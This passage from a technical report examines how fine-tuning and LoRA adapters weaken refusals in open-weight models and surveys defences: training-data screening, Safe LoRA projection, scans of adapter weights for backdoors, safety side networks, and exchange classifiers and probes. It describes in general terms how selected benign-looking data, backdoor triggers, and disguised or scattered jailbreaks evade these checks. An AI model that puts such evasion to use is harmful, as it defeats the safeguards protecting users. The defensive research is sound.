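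Fine-tuning on deliberately selected examples can do similar damage with far less data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by He and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on 100 selected, harmless-looking examples complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. When Li and colleagues retrained all the weights on ten such selected examples, the refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 100% to 22% on Qwen3-4B Instruct. A filter that checks only for harmful content would probably pass these examples, so screening the training data gives an operator limited protection.

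### Refusal rates before and after harmless training

Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs provide the broadest recent comparison of accidental erosion. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on four open-weight models, with one pass through each dataset, and measured refusals on seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the average refusal rate across the seven sets, in per cent. A dash means they did not run that combination.

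| Model | Before | After maths | After code | After general instructions | After medical | After legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 77.5 | 51.1 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | 72.5 | 13.6 | 33.9 | 62.4 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 47.2 | 43.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5 | 60.9 | 65.2 | 34.4 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Maths training had little effect, while training on general instructions caused a large drop in every model. Code training had almost no effect on Qwen3 4B but removed most of Llama 3.2 3B's refusals, so neither the model nor the subject of the training data is enough on its own to predict the result. Each figure comes from a single run, which makes differences of a few points hard to interpret.

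The Llama 3.2 3B result is relevant to the database assistant in the first section, which uses the same base model. Database queries are a kind of code, but the experiment used general programming tasks, so the effect of "sql-lora" could be much smaller or larger.

In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate fell from 87% to 57.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 96% to 81.5% on another set, AdvBench. Its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so an operator who tested only its medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

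The 2025 and 2026 measurements of accidental erosion described here use models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. They are a reasonable guide for an operator adapting a small open-weight model, but it isn't clear how well they apply to the largest hosted models.

### When accidental erosion is small

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada found much smaller changes in many cases (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, using LoRA ranks of 16 and 64 and up to five passes through the data. They reported the version that performed best on the new task, the one an operator would probably deploy. The table shows the percentage of 1,840 harmful prompts that drew a reply the grading model considered harmful.

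| Training data (number of examples) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Maths problems (7,473) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning (8,500) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science (2,201) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (9,064) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

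The 8-billion-parameter models changed by less than three points, apart from the two high figures for multiple-choice science, which are mostly due to a grading error. Qwen3 4B, which started out the least safe, improved on the other three tasks. Safety generally got worse during the first and second passes through the data and then recovered. It is unclear why safety recovered, but the recovery may partly explain why Seth and colleagues, who stopped after one pass, saw larger losses.

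Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared 235 harmless fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA at rank 4 and three other lightweight methods, with about 20,800 conversational examples per run. Safety fell by an average of 2.58 points on a 100-point scale, a drop that was not statistically significant. LoRA usually preserved safety or improved it slightly. The larger losses came from methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and learn extra input for it. Gemma 7B was the only base model with a significant average decline.

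That average combines significant falls in scores for requests about child abuse, adult content, fraud and privacy violations with a rise for requests about malware. Taraghi and colleagues excluded 29 models that failed to run properly or had lost much of their conversational ability, and acknowledge that this could have left out the worst cases. In a smaller follow-up with coding data, overall safety did fall significantly.

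The training data may explain some of the difference between these mild results and the steep drops that Seth and colleagues measured. Half of Taraghi and colleagues' data came from conversations written by ChatGPT, and both of their datasets had been carefully cleaned. Fine-tuning on answers from an assistant that was itself trained to be safe may preserve more of a model's safe behaviour than fine-tuning on answers from other sources, though neither study tested this.

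Adapter rank explains less of the safety loss, since the sharpest accidental losses here occurred at rank 16, while some adapters at rank 64 did little harm. Taraghi and colleagues also found that varying the rank changed the size of the effects without reversing the general pattern. Operators therefore can't assume that a low-rank adapter is safe.

Several teams have measured how maths training affects the safety of Llama 3.1 8B. Seth and colleagues found a 2.8-point drop in refusals, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a 1.8-point rise in harmful replies. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, describes the safety loss from LoRA training on the same set of maths problems as substantial, though smaller than the loss from harmful data. Maths is probably among the safer subjects to train on, but results can vary with the training recipe and the test.

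### What refusal tests can miss

If a model already refuses few requests of a certain kind, fine-tuning can't reduce its refusals much. Li and colleagues tested a malicious adapter on 99 jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-4B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 99% to 9%. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct refused only 5% of the prompts with the adapter, but it had refused just 2% without it, so its final refusal rate is almost no evidence of what the adapter did.

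A low starting refusal rate can also hide serious damage. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. When it was pressed to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero. That drop understates the change because the rate had so little room to fall. The share of replies that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A general safety test or a count of refusals on the lending prompts would have missed most of this.

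Automated graders also make mistakes. The multiple-choice training in the Canadian study taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they often answered harmful requests the same way. A reply of "C" to a request for dangerous instructions contains no such instructions, but the grading model, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the coherence of replies as well as their safety.

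Simpler graders search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They can count a reply as a refusal because it opens politely, even if it goes on to help, and they can miss a safe answer that contains none of the expected phrases. The choice of grader may partly explain why different tests of the same model give such different results. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Seth and colleagues graded the HarmBench replies with a trained classifier and the AdvBench replies with phrase matching, so the gap could come from the requests, the graders or both.

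Some tests count a safe reply as compliance, for example when a model answers a dangerous question by explaining the risks and suggesting where to get help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates for this reason.

An accurately measured drop in refusal rate shows that the weights now provide less protection against the requests in the benchmark, but not how much harm will follow. Seth and colleagues point out that lower refusal rates are not evidence that their models gained dangerous knowledge. A small model may comply with a request but get the instructions wrong, or give information that is easy to find elsewhere. In a deployed system, a guard classifier may also block the reply.

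### Estimating harm from an adapter's weights

Testing refusals requires hundreds of prompts and a reliable grader. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, examined whether problems could be detected from an adapter's weights before running the model. The experiment used 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Ten were healthy adapters trained on good answers. Another 14 were trained by direct preference optimisation with reversed preferences, which favoured the more harmful reply in eight cases and the less helpful one in six. Ten more were made by a method that edits the weights directly, without training, and four were left over from an earlier trial.

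The trained adapters had rank 8 and altered two matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. For each of these 56 matrices, Paul multiplied out the adapter's correction, ΔW = BA, and applied singular value decomposition. This technique splits a matrix into separate directions and gives each a singular value, σ, that measures its strength. Some of the resulting features describe the overall size of the correction. Others describe its shape, such as the stable rank:

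stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. A correction with singular values of 4, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 24/16, or 1.5, so one direction dominates. A third group of features measures how closely the correction's main directions match those of an average healthy adapter, and this group was the most informative. A simple statistical classifier used all the features to estimate the probability that the adapter had drifted from healthy behaviour.

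The classifier separated healthy from drifted adapters without error on the 11 it had not seen in training. Paul then tested 24 adapters on 330 harmful instructions: the ten healthy ones and the 14 trained with reversed preferences to favour harmful replies. On average, the healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of the instructions and the other 14 with 26.6%. Across all 24, the rank correlation between the classifier's drift probability and harmful compliance was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both put the adapters in the same order.

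Despite that correlation, the classifier mostly divided the adapters into two groups and did not rank them by severity. Healthy adapters had drift probabilities near 0.001 and the others near 0.999. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near 0.999, although they complied with only 15.3% of the harmful instructions. Among the eight trained to favour harmful replies, the size of the correction tracked harmful compliance almost perfectly, but this result was exploratory and based on very few adapters.

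The method also failed on adapters made by a different process. A classifier trained on the reversed-preference adapters rated every adapter made without training as healthier than any reversed-preference one. The adapters made without training produced incoherent text, so the failure may be due more to how Paul made them than to the classifier. Grading their replies raised the same problem as in the Canadian study. A small version of Llama Guard marked nearly all of the garbled replies to harmful prompts as unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of a sample of 300 to be harmful.

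Paul's drifted adapters were all deliberately made to behave badly. None had lost refusals by accident, and Paul expects adapters like that to be harder to detect. So the method can't yet replace testing the model's replies when an adapter has been trained on ordinary business data.

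## Checks and limits on fine-tuning and adapters

A provider or operator can limit the damage that fine-tuning can do to refusals at several stages. Before training, it can decide who may train a model and on what data. During training, it can change the objective to take refusals into account. Afterwards, it can correct the adapter's weights or test the finished model, and it can inspect the file before loading someone else's adapter. One control seldom makes up for the lack of another. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A defence's success also depended on the model's architecture and existing safety training.

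### Who can start a training job

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On July 2, it did the same for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its notice, so there is no basis for calling it a safety decision.

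The closure still limits risk, because after January 6 customers can't weaken a model's refusals through this service. It doesn't affect the fine-tuned models they already have, which OpenAI will keep serving until it retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027. If a base model stays available longer, a customer who discovers weak refusals after January 6 won't be able to train a corrected version and will have to rely on the prompt, filters or a different model.

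Customers can also take their data elsewhere. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct among the models that customers can train on Azure, its cloud service. Anyone who trains an open-weight model on private hardware needs no provider's permission.

Within a customer's organisation on Azure, an ordinary user can train a model, but only someone with an owner's role can deploy it. The organisation can run its own refusal test between the two steps. Azure also offers an option to deploy an OpenAI model automatically as soon as training succeeds, so an organisation that wants to test first has to leave it off.

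### Azure's screening of training data

Azure checks a fine-tuning job before and after training. AliciaFrame (2024) introduced both checks in a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, explaining that customers worried about accidentally removing a model's safety behaviour and that Microsoft wanted to prevent people from deliberately adapting a powerful model for harm.

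The first check looks for four kinds of content in the training data: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the job fails if the service finds such content above a set severity level, and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Microsoft does not publish this level, and customers cannot change it. It is separate from the content filters they configure for deployed models, so permission to loosen those filters does not affect it.

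That page names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft's newer guide covers more models, including GPT-5 in private preview. It says that a customer who pauses a job gets a deployable copy of the model only after safety evaluations finish, which indicates that these evaluations still take place. Pausing works only for OpenAI's models, so a customer who trains one of the open-weight models in the guide should ask Microsoft whether the same checks and thresholds apply.

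Training data that looks harmless but weakens a model's refusals can pass this check, as it can any screen for harmful content. The four categories also don't cover help with fraud or hacking, though some examples of it might trigger the check for other reasons.

The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its risk. In the 2023 experiment, ten openly harmful examples were enough to undo many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Azure requires at least ten training examples, and Microsoft's guide describes ten as too few to noticeably influence the model's replies, which may be true of a new skill but is doubtful for refusals.

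The check can also reject data that a customer has a good reason to use. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because of 70 flags for violence. The organisation was building a classifier and considered the flagged examples essential. Microsoft had already allowed it to modify content filters at deployment, and Ayala asked whether it could get a similar exception for training.

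Such a classifier may need to learn from violent text, but the check does not take the text's purpose into account. The error message also referred to the validation file, which holds examples for measuring progress and does not normally change the model's weights. One complaint does not show how often this happens, but it does show a drawback of using the same thresholds for everyone: a customer with a legitimate reason for an exception has no setting to change.

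### Protecting refusals during training

A developer can add safety examples to the training data so that the model also learns to refuse harmful requests. The number of examples matters a great deal. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested two such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first, SafeInstr, adds harmful requests paired with safe answers. The second, Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, links safe answers to a secret phrase that the provider later adds to prompts.

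After training on the 50,098 general instructions in Alpaca, the model failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful test requests. The rate was 80% with SafeInstr and 83.3% with the secret phrase. Both methods did poorly, but each used only about ten safety examples, and both did much better when the rest of the training set was small. Operators who mix in safety examples should therefore use more of them for larger datasets.

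A developer can also write the protection into the training problem as a constraint. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) takes this approach, which in simplified form is:

minimise over θ: L_task(θ), subject to f_θ(x) ≈ f_0(x) for every x in H

Here H is a set of harmful prompts, f_θ(x) is the reply to prompt x from the model being fine-tuned, and f_0(x) is the reply from the model before fine-tuning. Training can make any change that improves performance on the new task, as long as replies to the prompts in H stay roughly the same.

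Within a single layer, a correction ΔW meets this condition exactly when ΔWh = 0 for every internal input h that the harmful prompts produce. The correction can still change the layer's output for other inputs, which is how the model learns the new task. But the protection is only as broad as H. If H has many requests about weapons and none about fraud, the constraint doesn't directly protect the model's refusals to help with fraud.

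### Correcting a finished adapter with Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues' method, constrains the adapter after the adapter is trained and needs no extra data. It assumes that post-training moved the base model's weights in directions that matter for safety, and that an adapter does the most damage when it moves them in other directions.

For each layer, Safe LoRA starts with the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the base model:

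V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

With open-weight models, these are usually the assistant version and the pretrained-only version that the developer has published. The method then builds a matrix C that projects any correction onto the subspace that V defines:

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Next it measures how similar the adapter's correction is to its own projection:

s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖CΔW‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW if s is below a threshold τ, and otherwise leaves ΔW unchanged.

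Suppose post-training moved a layer along only the first of two directions, and fine-tuning then moved it by (1, 4). The projection keeps only the first component, leaving (1, 0). The similarity between the update and its projection is 1/√17, or about 0.24. If τ is 0.35, the similarity is below the threshold, so Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projection, which removes whatever the adapter had learned along the second direction. An update of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged, although its second component is just as large.

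The matrix inverse is slow to compute, so Hsu and colleagues also proposed replacing C with VVᵀ/‖V‖, and their main results match this version. The substitute takes 0.0086 seconds to generate instead of 2.17, and it worked slightly better than the exact formula in their comparison. It gives more weight to the directions in which post-training changed the layer most, so it isn't strictly a projection.

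The method was tested on a summarisation task, with 1,000 dialogues for training and 200 for testing. Some runs added 100 openly harmful examples. The summary score in the table measures the word overlap between a summary and a human-written one, in per cent. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, judged by searching its replies for refusal phrases.

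| Model | Training data | Summary score, LoRA | Summary score, Safe LoRA | Not refused, LoRA | Not refused, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogues only | 49.6 | 51.0 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogues and harmful examples | 50.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogues only | 49.0 | 47.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogues and harmful examples | 49.4 | 49.0 | 20.6 | 10.3 |

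When the training data included harmful examples, Safe LoRA lowered the summary score by less than one point and restored most of the refusals Llama 2 had lost. On Llama 3, it removed about half of the non-refusals. The least favourable result was for Llama 3 trained on harmless data, where the summary score fell by 1.4 points and refusals barely changed. Llama 2's score rose by the same amount in the equivalent test, so with 200 test dialogues these differences may be due to chance.

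Hsu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples alone. The resulting model failed to refuse 95.8% of harmful requests. After they projected every layer, that figure returned to its original 3.0%, and the model's score for general conversation returned to about its original level. This test shows that Safe LoRA can neutralise a malicious adapter, but deleting the adapter would have achieved the same thing. The summarisation results are better evidence for the harder claim that Safe LoRA can remove the damage and keep the new skill.

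The threshold sets the balance between the two. At 0.35, Safe LoRA projected seven of the layers in the Llama 2 summarisation adapter, or about 11%, and projecting more tended to lower the summary score. Llama 3 needed projection in about 35% of its layers, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to weaker alignment in the original model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which compared its method with Safe LoRA, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 across four model families. An operator therefore can't expect 0.35 to give the same result as in the original experiments.

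The work on Safe LoRA dates from 2024 and used models that are now old. The term "safety-aligned" overstates how specific its subspace is to safety, because V contains everything that post-training changed, including the ability to hold a conversation, and Ponkshe and colleagues had difficulty separating safety updates from capability updates. Hsu and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the method might adapt to it. The method requires both sets of weights, so the provider of a closed hosted model could apply it, but a customer couldn't.

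*CSULoRA* (2026) uses the same basic idea with a gentler correction. Safe LoRA either projects a whole layer or leaves it untouched. CSULoRA instead splits each adapter update into parts that are fully aligned, partly aligned and not aligned with an estimated safety subspace, then leaves the fully aligned part unchanged and shrinks the others.

A simplified version of the problem shows the difference. For the update (1, 4), the method would keep the 1 and replace the 4 with the value x that minimises:

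(x − 4)² + λx²

The first term penalises changing the adapter and the second penalises movement outside the safety subspace. The solution is x = 4/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, the update becomes (1, 2), while full projection, which is equivalent to an infinitely large λ, would give (1, 0). A finite λ keeps more of what the adapter learned than full projection does, but if λ is too small, more of the harm also remains. *CSULoRA* reports substantially fewer successful attacks than standard LoRA and earlier defences, while keeping most of the gain on the new task.

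### Azure's test of the finished model

Azure runs its second check after training, before the customer can deploy the model. The service holds simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model and checks its replies for the same four kinds of harmful content. If harmful replies exceed an acceptable rate, the service blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories caused the failure. As with the data check, Microsoft sets the threshold and customers can't change it. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run that fails this check.

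Microsoft does not publish the acceptable rate. For its general safety evaluation tools, it defines a "defect rate" as the percentage of test cases whose content exceeds a threshold on a severity scale. If 6 replies out of 200 exceed the threshold, the defect rate is 3%. The check on fine-tuned models uses the company's built-in risk and safety metrics, so it probably computes something similar.

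This test examines the model's behaviour, so it can catch accidental erosion that a screen of the training data would miss. But it compares the result with a fixed limit, not with the base model. If the limit were 5%, a model whose rate of harmful replies had risen from 1% to 4% would pass. The customer would not learn of the rise, since the service keeps only the verdict of "deployable" or "not deployable". An operator who needs to know how much fine-tuning changed the model has to test it before and after.

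General conversations are also unlikely to reveal faults that appear only in particular circumstances. A loan assistant that has become more likely to break fair-lending rules might behave well in a simulated chat that never mentions lending. A backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, would go undetected unless the test happened to include that trigger.

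Tests of this kind can produce different results on the same data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini model had failed OpenAI's post-training check. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed too. A reply in the thread stated that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. The training data paired requests for data analysis with plans for carrying them out, so the most likely explanation is a fault or change in the check. A control map therefore needs to record the date of the result as well as the model's version.

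### Scanning an adapter before loading it

An operator who downloads an adapter from a public library usually has neither the training data nor any control over the training. Running the adapter on test prompts may not expose a backdoor, because the operator doesn't know the trigger. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of backdoors in the weights, much as Paul did for adapters that favour harmful replies.

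Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule (when the trigger appears, give this response). Learning one simple rule should concentrate an adapter's correction in a few directions. They looked at four matrices in one late layer of the model and calculated five statistics for each, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Two of the statistics describe the size of the correction and one describes how unevenly its individual entries are distributed. The other two measure concentration from the singular values σ:

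E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the σ

An adapter with singular values of 4, 2 and 2 has an E of 0.5 and an H of about 1.04. With values of 7, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is the same but E rises to 0.875 and H falls to about 0.46. A high E and a low H are therefore grounds for suspicion.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to combine the 20 numbers, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. They trained a separate classifier for each of three small models: Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They tested each one on 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters not used in training, and all three classifiers sorted every adapter correctly.

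Fifty harmless adapters are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. Even if the true rate were almost 6%, about one in twenty tests of this size would produce no false alarms. With that false positive rate, scanning 10,000 harmless adapters would wrongly flag nearly 600.

The harmless test adapters also came from four public datasets already used to calibrate the classifiers, though the adapters were new, so none covered an unfamiliar kind of task. An adapter like "sql-lora", the database adapter from the first section, might have a concentrated correction just because it teaches a narrow skill. The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would flag it.

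Each new model family needs its own labelled set of harmless and backdoored adapters, because the features that reveal a backdoor differ between families. The unevenness of the entries was the best single clue in Llama, while the two measures of concentration were the best clues in Qwen and Gemma. The experiment also assumes that the attacker is not trying to evade the scan. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the scan could try to make the correction less conspicuous, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. Paul's classifier failed on adapters made by an unfamiliar process, which is another reason to expect the scan to perform poorly on attacks unlike those in the calibration set.

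*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a scan that needs less computation, taking less than a second on an ordinary processor. It measures the size of every correction in an adapter (196 in a rank-16 adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B), reduces these measurements to one number, and compares that number with a published baseline. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found correction size to be one of their weakest clues, but they examined only one layer, whereas this scan covers the whole adapter.

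The operator learns from the result only that an adapter is unusual. Someone still has to run the adapter on test inputs to find out what it responds to. The scan also works only on a separate adapter file, so it has to take place before anyone merges the adapter into a base model.

### Adapters that carry a control

An operator can also use an adapter to add protection, most simply a LoRA adapter trained on safety data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends this as a plug-in patch, on the grounds that the adapter's corrections point in directions the model hardly uses for other work. The safety adapters' overlap with the model's main directions was typically below 0.1, where 0 means no overlap, compared with generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

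Low overlap does not guarantee that a model keeps its ordinary abilities. When Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple trained a LoRA safety adapter on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 51.2% to 46.0%. The two experiments used different models and data, so both results may be right for their own settings.

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design, in which the adapter is a small side network that runs next to the base model. In the most capable classifier version, the adapter is a smaller copy of the base model, with internal representations a sixteenth as wide. The adapter takes as input the values that the base model computes at every layer but feeds nothing back, so the base model's calculations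 stay the same.

When used as a classifier, the side network uses those values to judge whether a prompt or reply is unsafe. It reuses the base model's work, whereas a separate guard model has to process the text from the beginning. The side network adds less than 1% to the base model's computation, compared with 100% for a guard model as large as the base model.

Krishna and colleagues compared the side network with two separate guard models they trained, one about as small as the side network and one as large as the base model. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen unsafe item as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

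| Base model | Detector | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe replies | Errors in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Small guard model | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full-size guard model | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Small guard model | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | Side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
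| Mistral 7B | Full-size guard model | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The side network beat the small guard model on all four tasks and came close to or slightly beat the full-size one. Its biggest advantage was in finding factual errors in summaries, which requires more understanding than a very small model has. For unsafe prompts and replies, it beat the small guard model by only three points. AUC also doesn't show how many harmless requests the detector would block at the operator's chosen setting, which operators need to know.

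A side network can steer the model's replies as well as classify them. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. The steering version produces its own logits, and the system blends the two sets:

p = softmax( λ · z_base + (1 − λ) · z_adapter )

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose only two opening words are possible, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them logits of 2 and 0, so it opens with "Sorry" 12% of the time. The adapter gives them −1 and 3. With λ at 0.5, the blended logits are 0.5 and 1.5, and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 73%. An operator can change λ at any time without retraining the base model or the adapter.

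Steering every reply lowers quality, because a small side network writes less well than the base model. Krishna and colleagues therefore combined the two uses. A classifier first judges the prompt. If it seems safe, λ is 1 and the base model answers alone; otherwise, the adapter steers the reply. They tried this on Zephyr-7B with two steering adapters: an improved side network, and a copy of the base model's last two layers with LoRA safety training.

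| Version of Zephyr-7B | Conversation score (out of 10) | MMLU (%) | Harm score (lower is safer) | Jailbreak safety score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Classifier with steering side network | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Classifier with copied layers | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |

The steering side network matched or exceeded the safety of LoRA training and preserved more of the model's abilities, with less than 2% extra computation. The copied layers preserved almost all of those abilities but gave weaker protection. The side network may have done well partly because it generates replies only to prompts that seem unsafe, and refusing requires little capability.

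The harm score also favours models that give poor answers, because it rates an unhelpful answer to a dangerous question as safe. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier side network scored well partly for this reason.

This design depends heavily on the classifier. If it mistakes an unsafe prompt for a safe one, the base model, Zephyr, answers without steering, and it has little safety training of its own. Krishna and colleagues suggest adjusting λ gradually with the estimated risk, which would reduce the effect of a mistake. They also point out that an operator can replace a poor classifier without changing the rest of the system. A missed prompt would matter less with a base model trained to refuse unsafe requests, but they didn't test the steering on one because they chose Zephyr to measure the adapter's effect in isolation.

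The side network also has to match the model whose internal values it takes as input. Krishna and colleagues note that LoRA fine-tuning changes these values throughout the base model. If an operator trained a side network on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and then loaded the database adapter "sql-lora", the side network would receive values unlike those it was trained on. Its accuracy might fall, so the operator would have to test it again with the adapter loaded.

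## Classifiers and activation probes at the inference endpoint

Refusal training and safety adapters change how a model replies. At the inference endpoint, an operator can also examine the prompt, the reply or the model's activations, and stop a harmful exchange that the model would otherwise have completed. Because harmful requests are rare, a check that wrongly blocks only one harmless exchange in a thousand may still block far more ordinary users than attackers.

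### Input, output and exchange classifiers

An input classifier checks the prompt before the model replies, and an output classifier checks the reply, usually while the model is generating it. Some attacks can evade both because each classifier checks only half of the exchange. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through a long prompt, or get the model to word its reply so that it makes sense only alongside the prompt.

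Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, originally used one classifier of each kind. It trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules that permit, for instance, help with chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they also increased computation by 23.7% and caused extra refusals in 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

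*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt alone, then judges the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model generates them. A disguised reply is easier to recognise when read with the prompt that set up the disguise, and a scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer it.

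Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind. This does little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

Including the prompt can also bias the verdict on a reply. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, a downloadable guard model from Meta, on replies with and without their prompts. When both prompt and reply were harmful, the guard flagged the prompt but missed the harmful reply in 16% of cases if it classified the reply with the prompt, and in 26% if it classified the reply alone. When the prompt was harmful but the reply was safe, the guard flagged both in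 4% of cases if it classified them together, and in 1% if it classified the reply alone. The guard's verdict on the reply depended partly on the prompt, which helped it detect harm but also led it to flag some good refusals.

### A linear probe for streaming replies

An activation probe costs far less than a guard classifier, because the protected model has already computed the values the probe needs. At each token t, Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from every layer into one long list of numbers, ψₜ, and calculate:

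zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

W holds one learned weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. The logit zₜ can take any value, and σ converts it to a probability that the exchange is harmful. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this calculation takes an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

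A single odd token can produce a high logit, and in a streaming system one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply. The researchers therefore train the probe on the average of the last M logits, with M set to 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, where m = M

If one token has a logit of 12 and the 15 before it each have −4, the average is −3 and the probability is about 5%. Without smoothing, that token alone would give a probability above 99.99%. In use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces the fixed window, so the server needs to store only one number.

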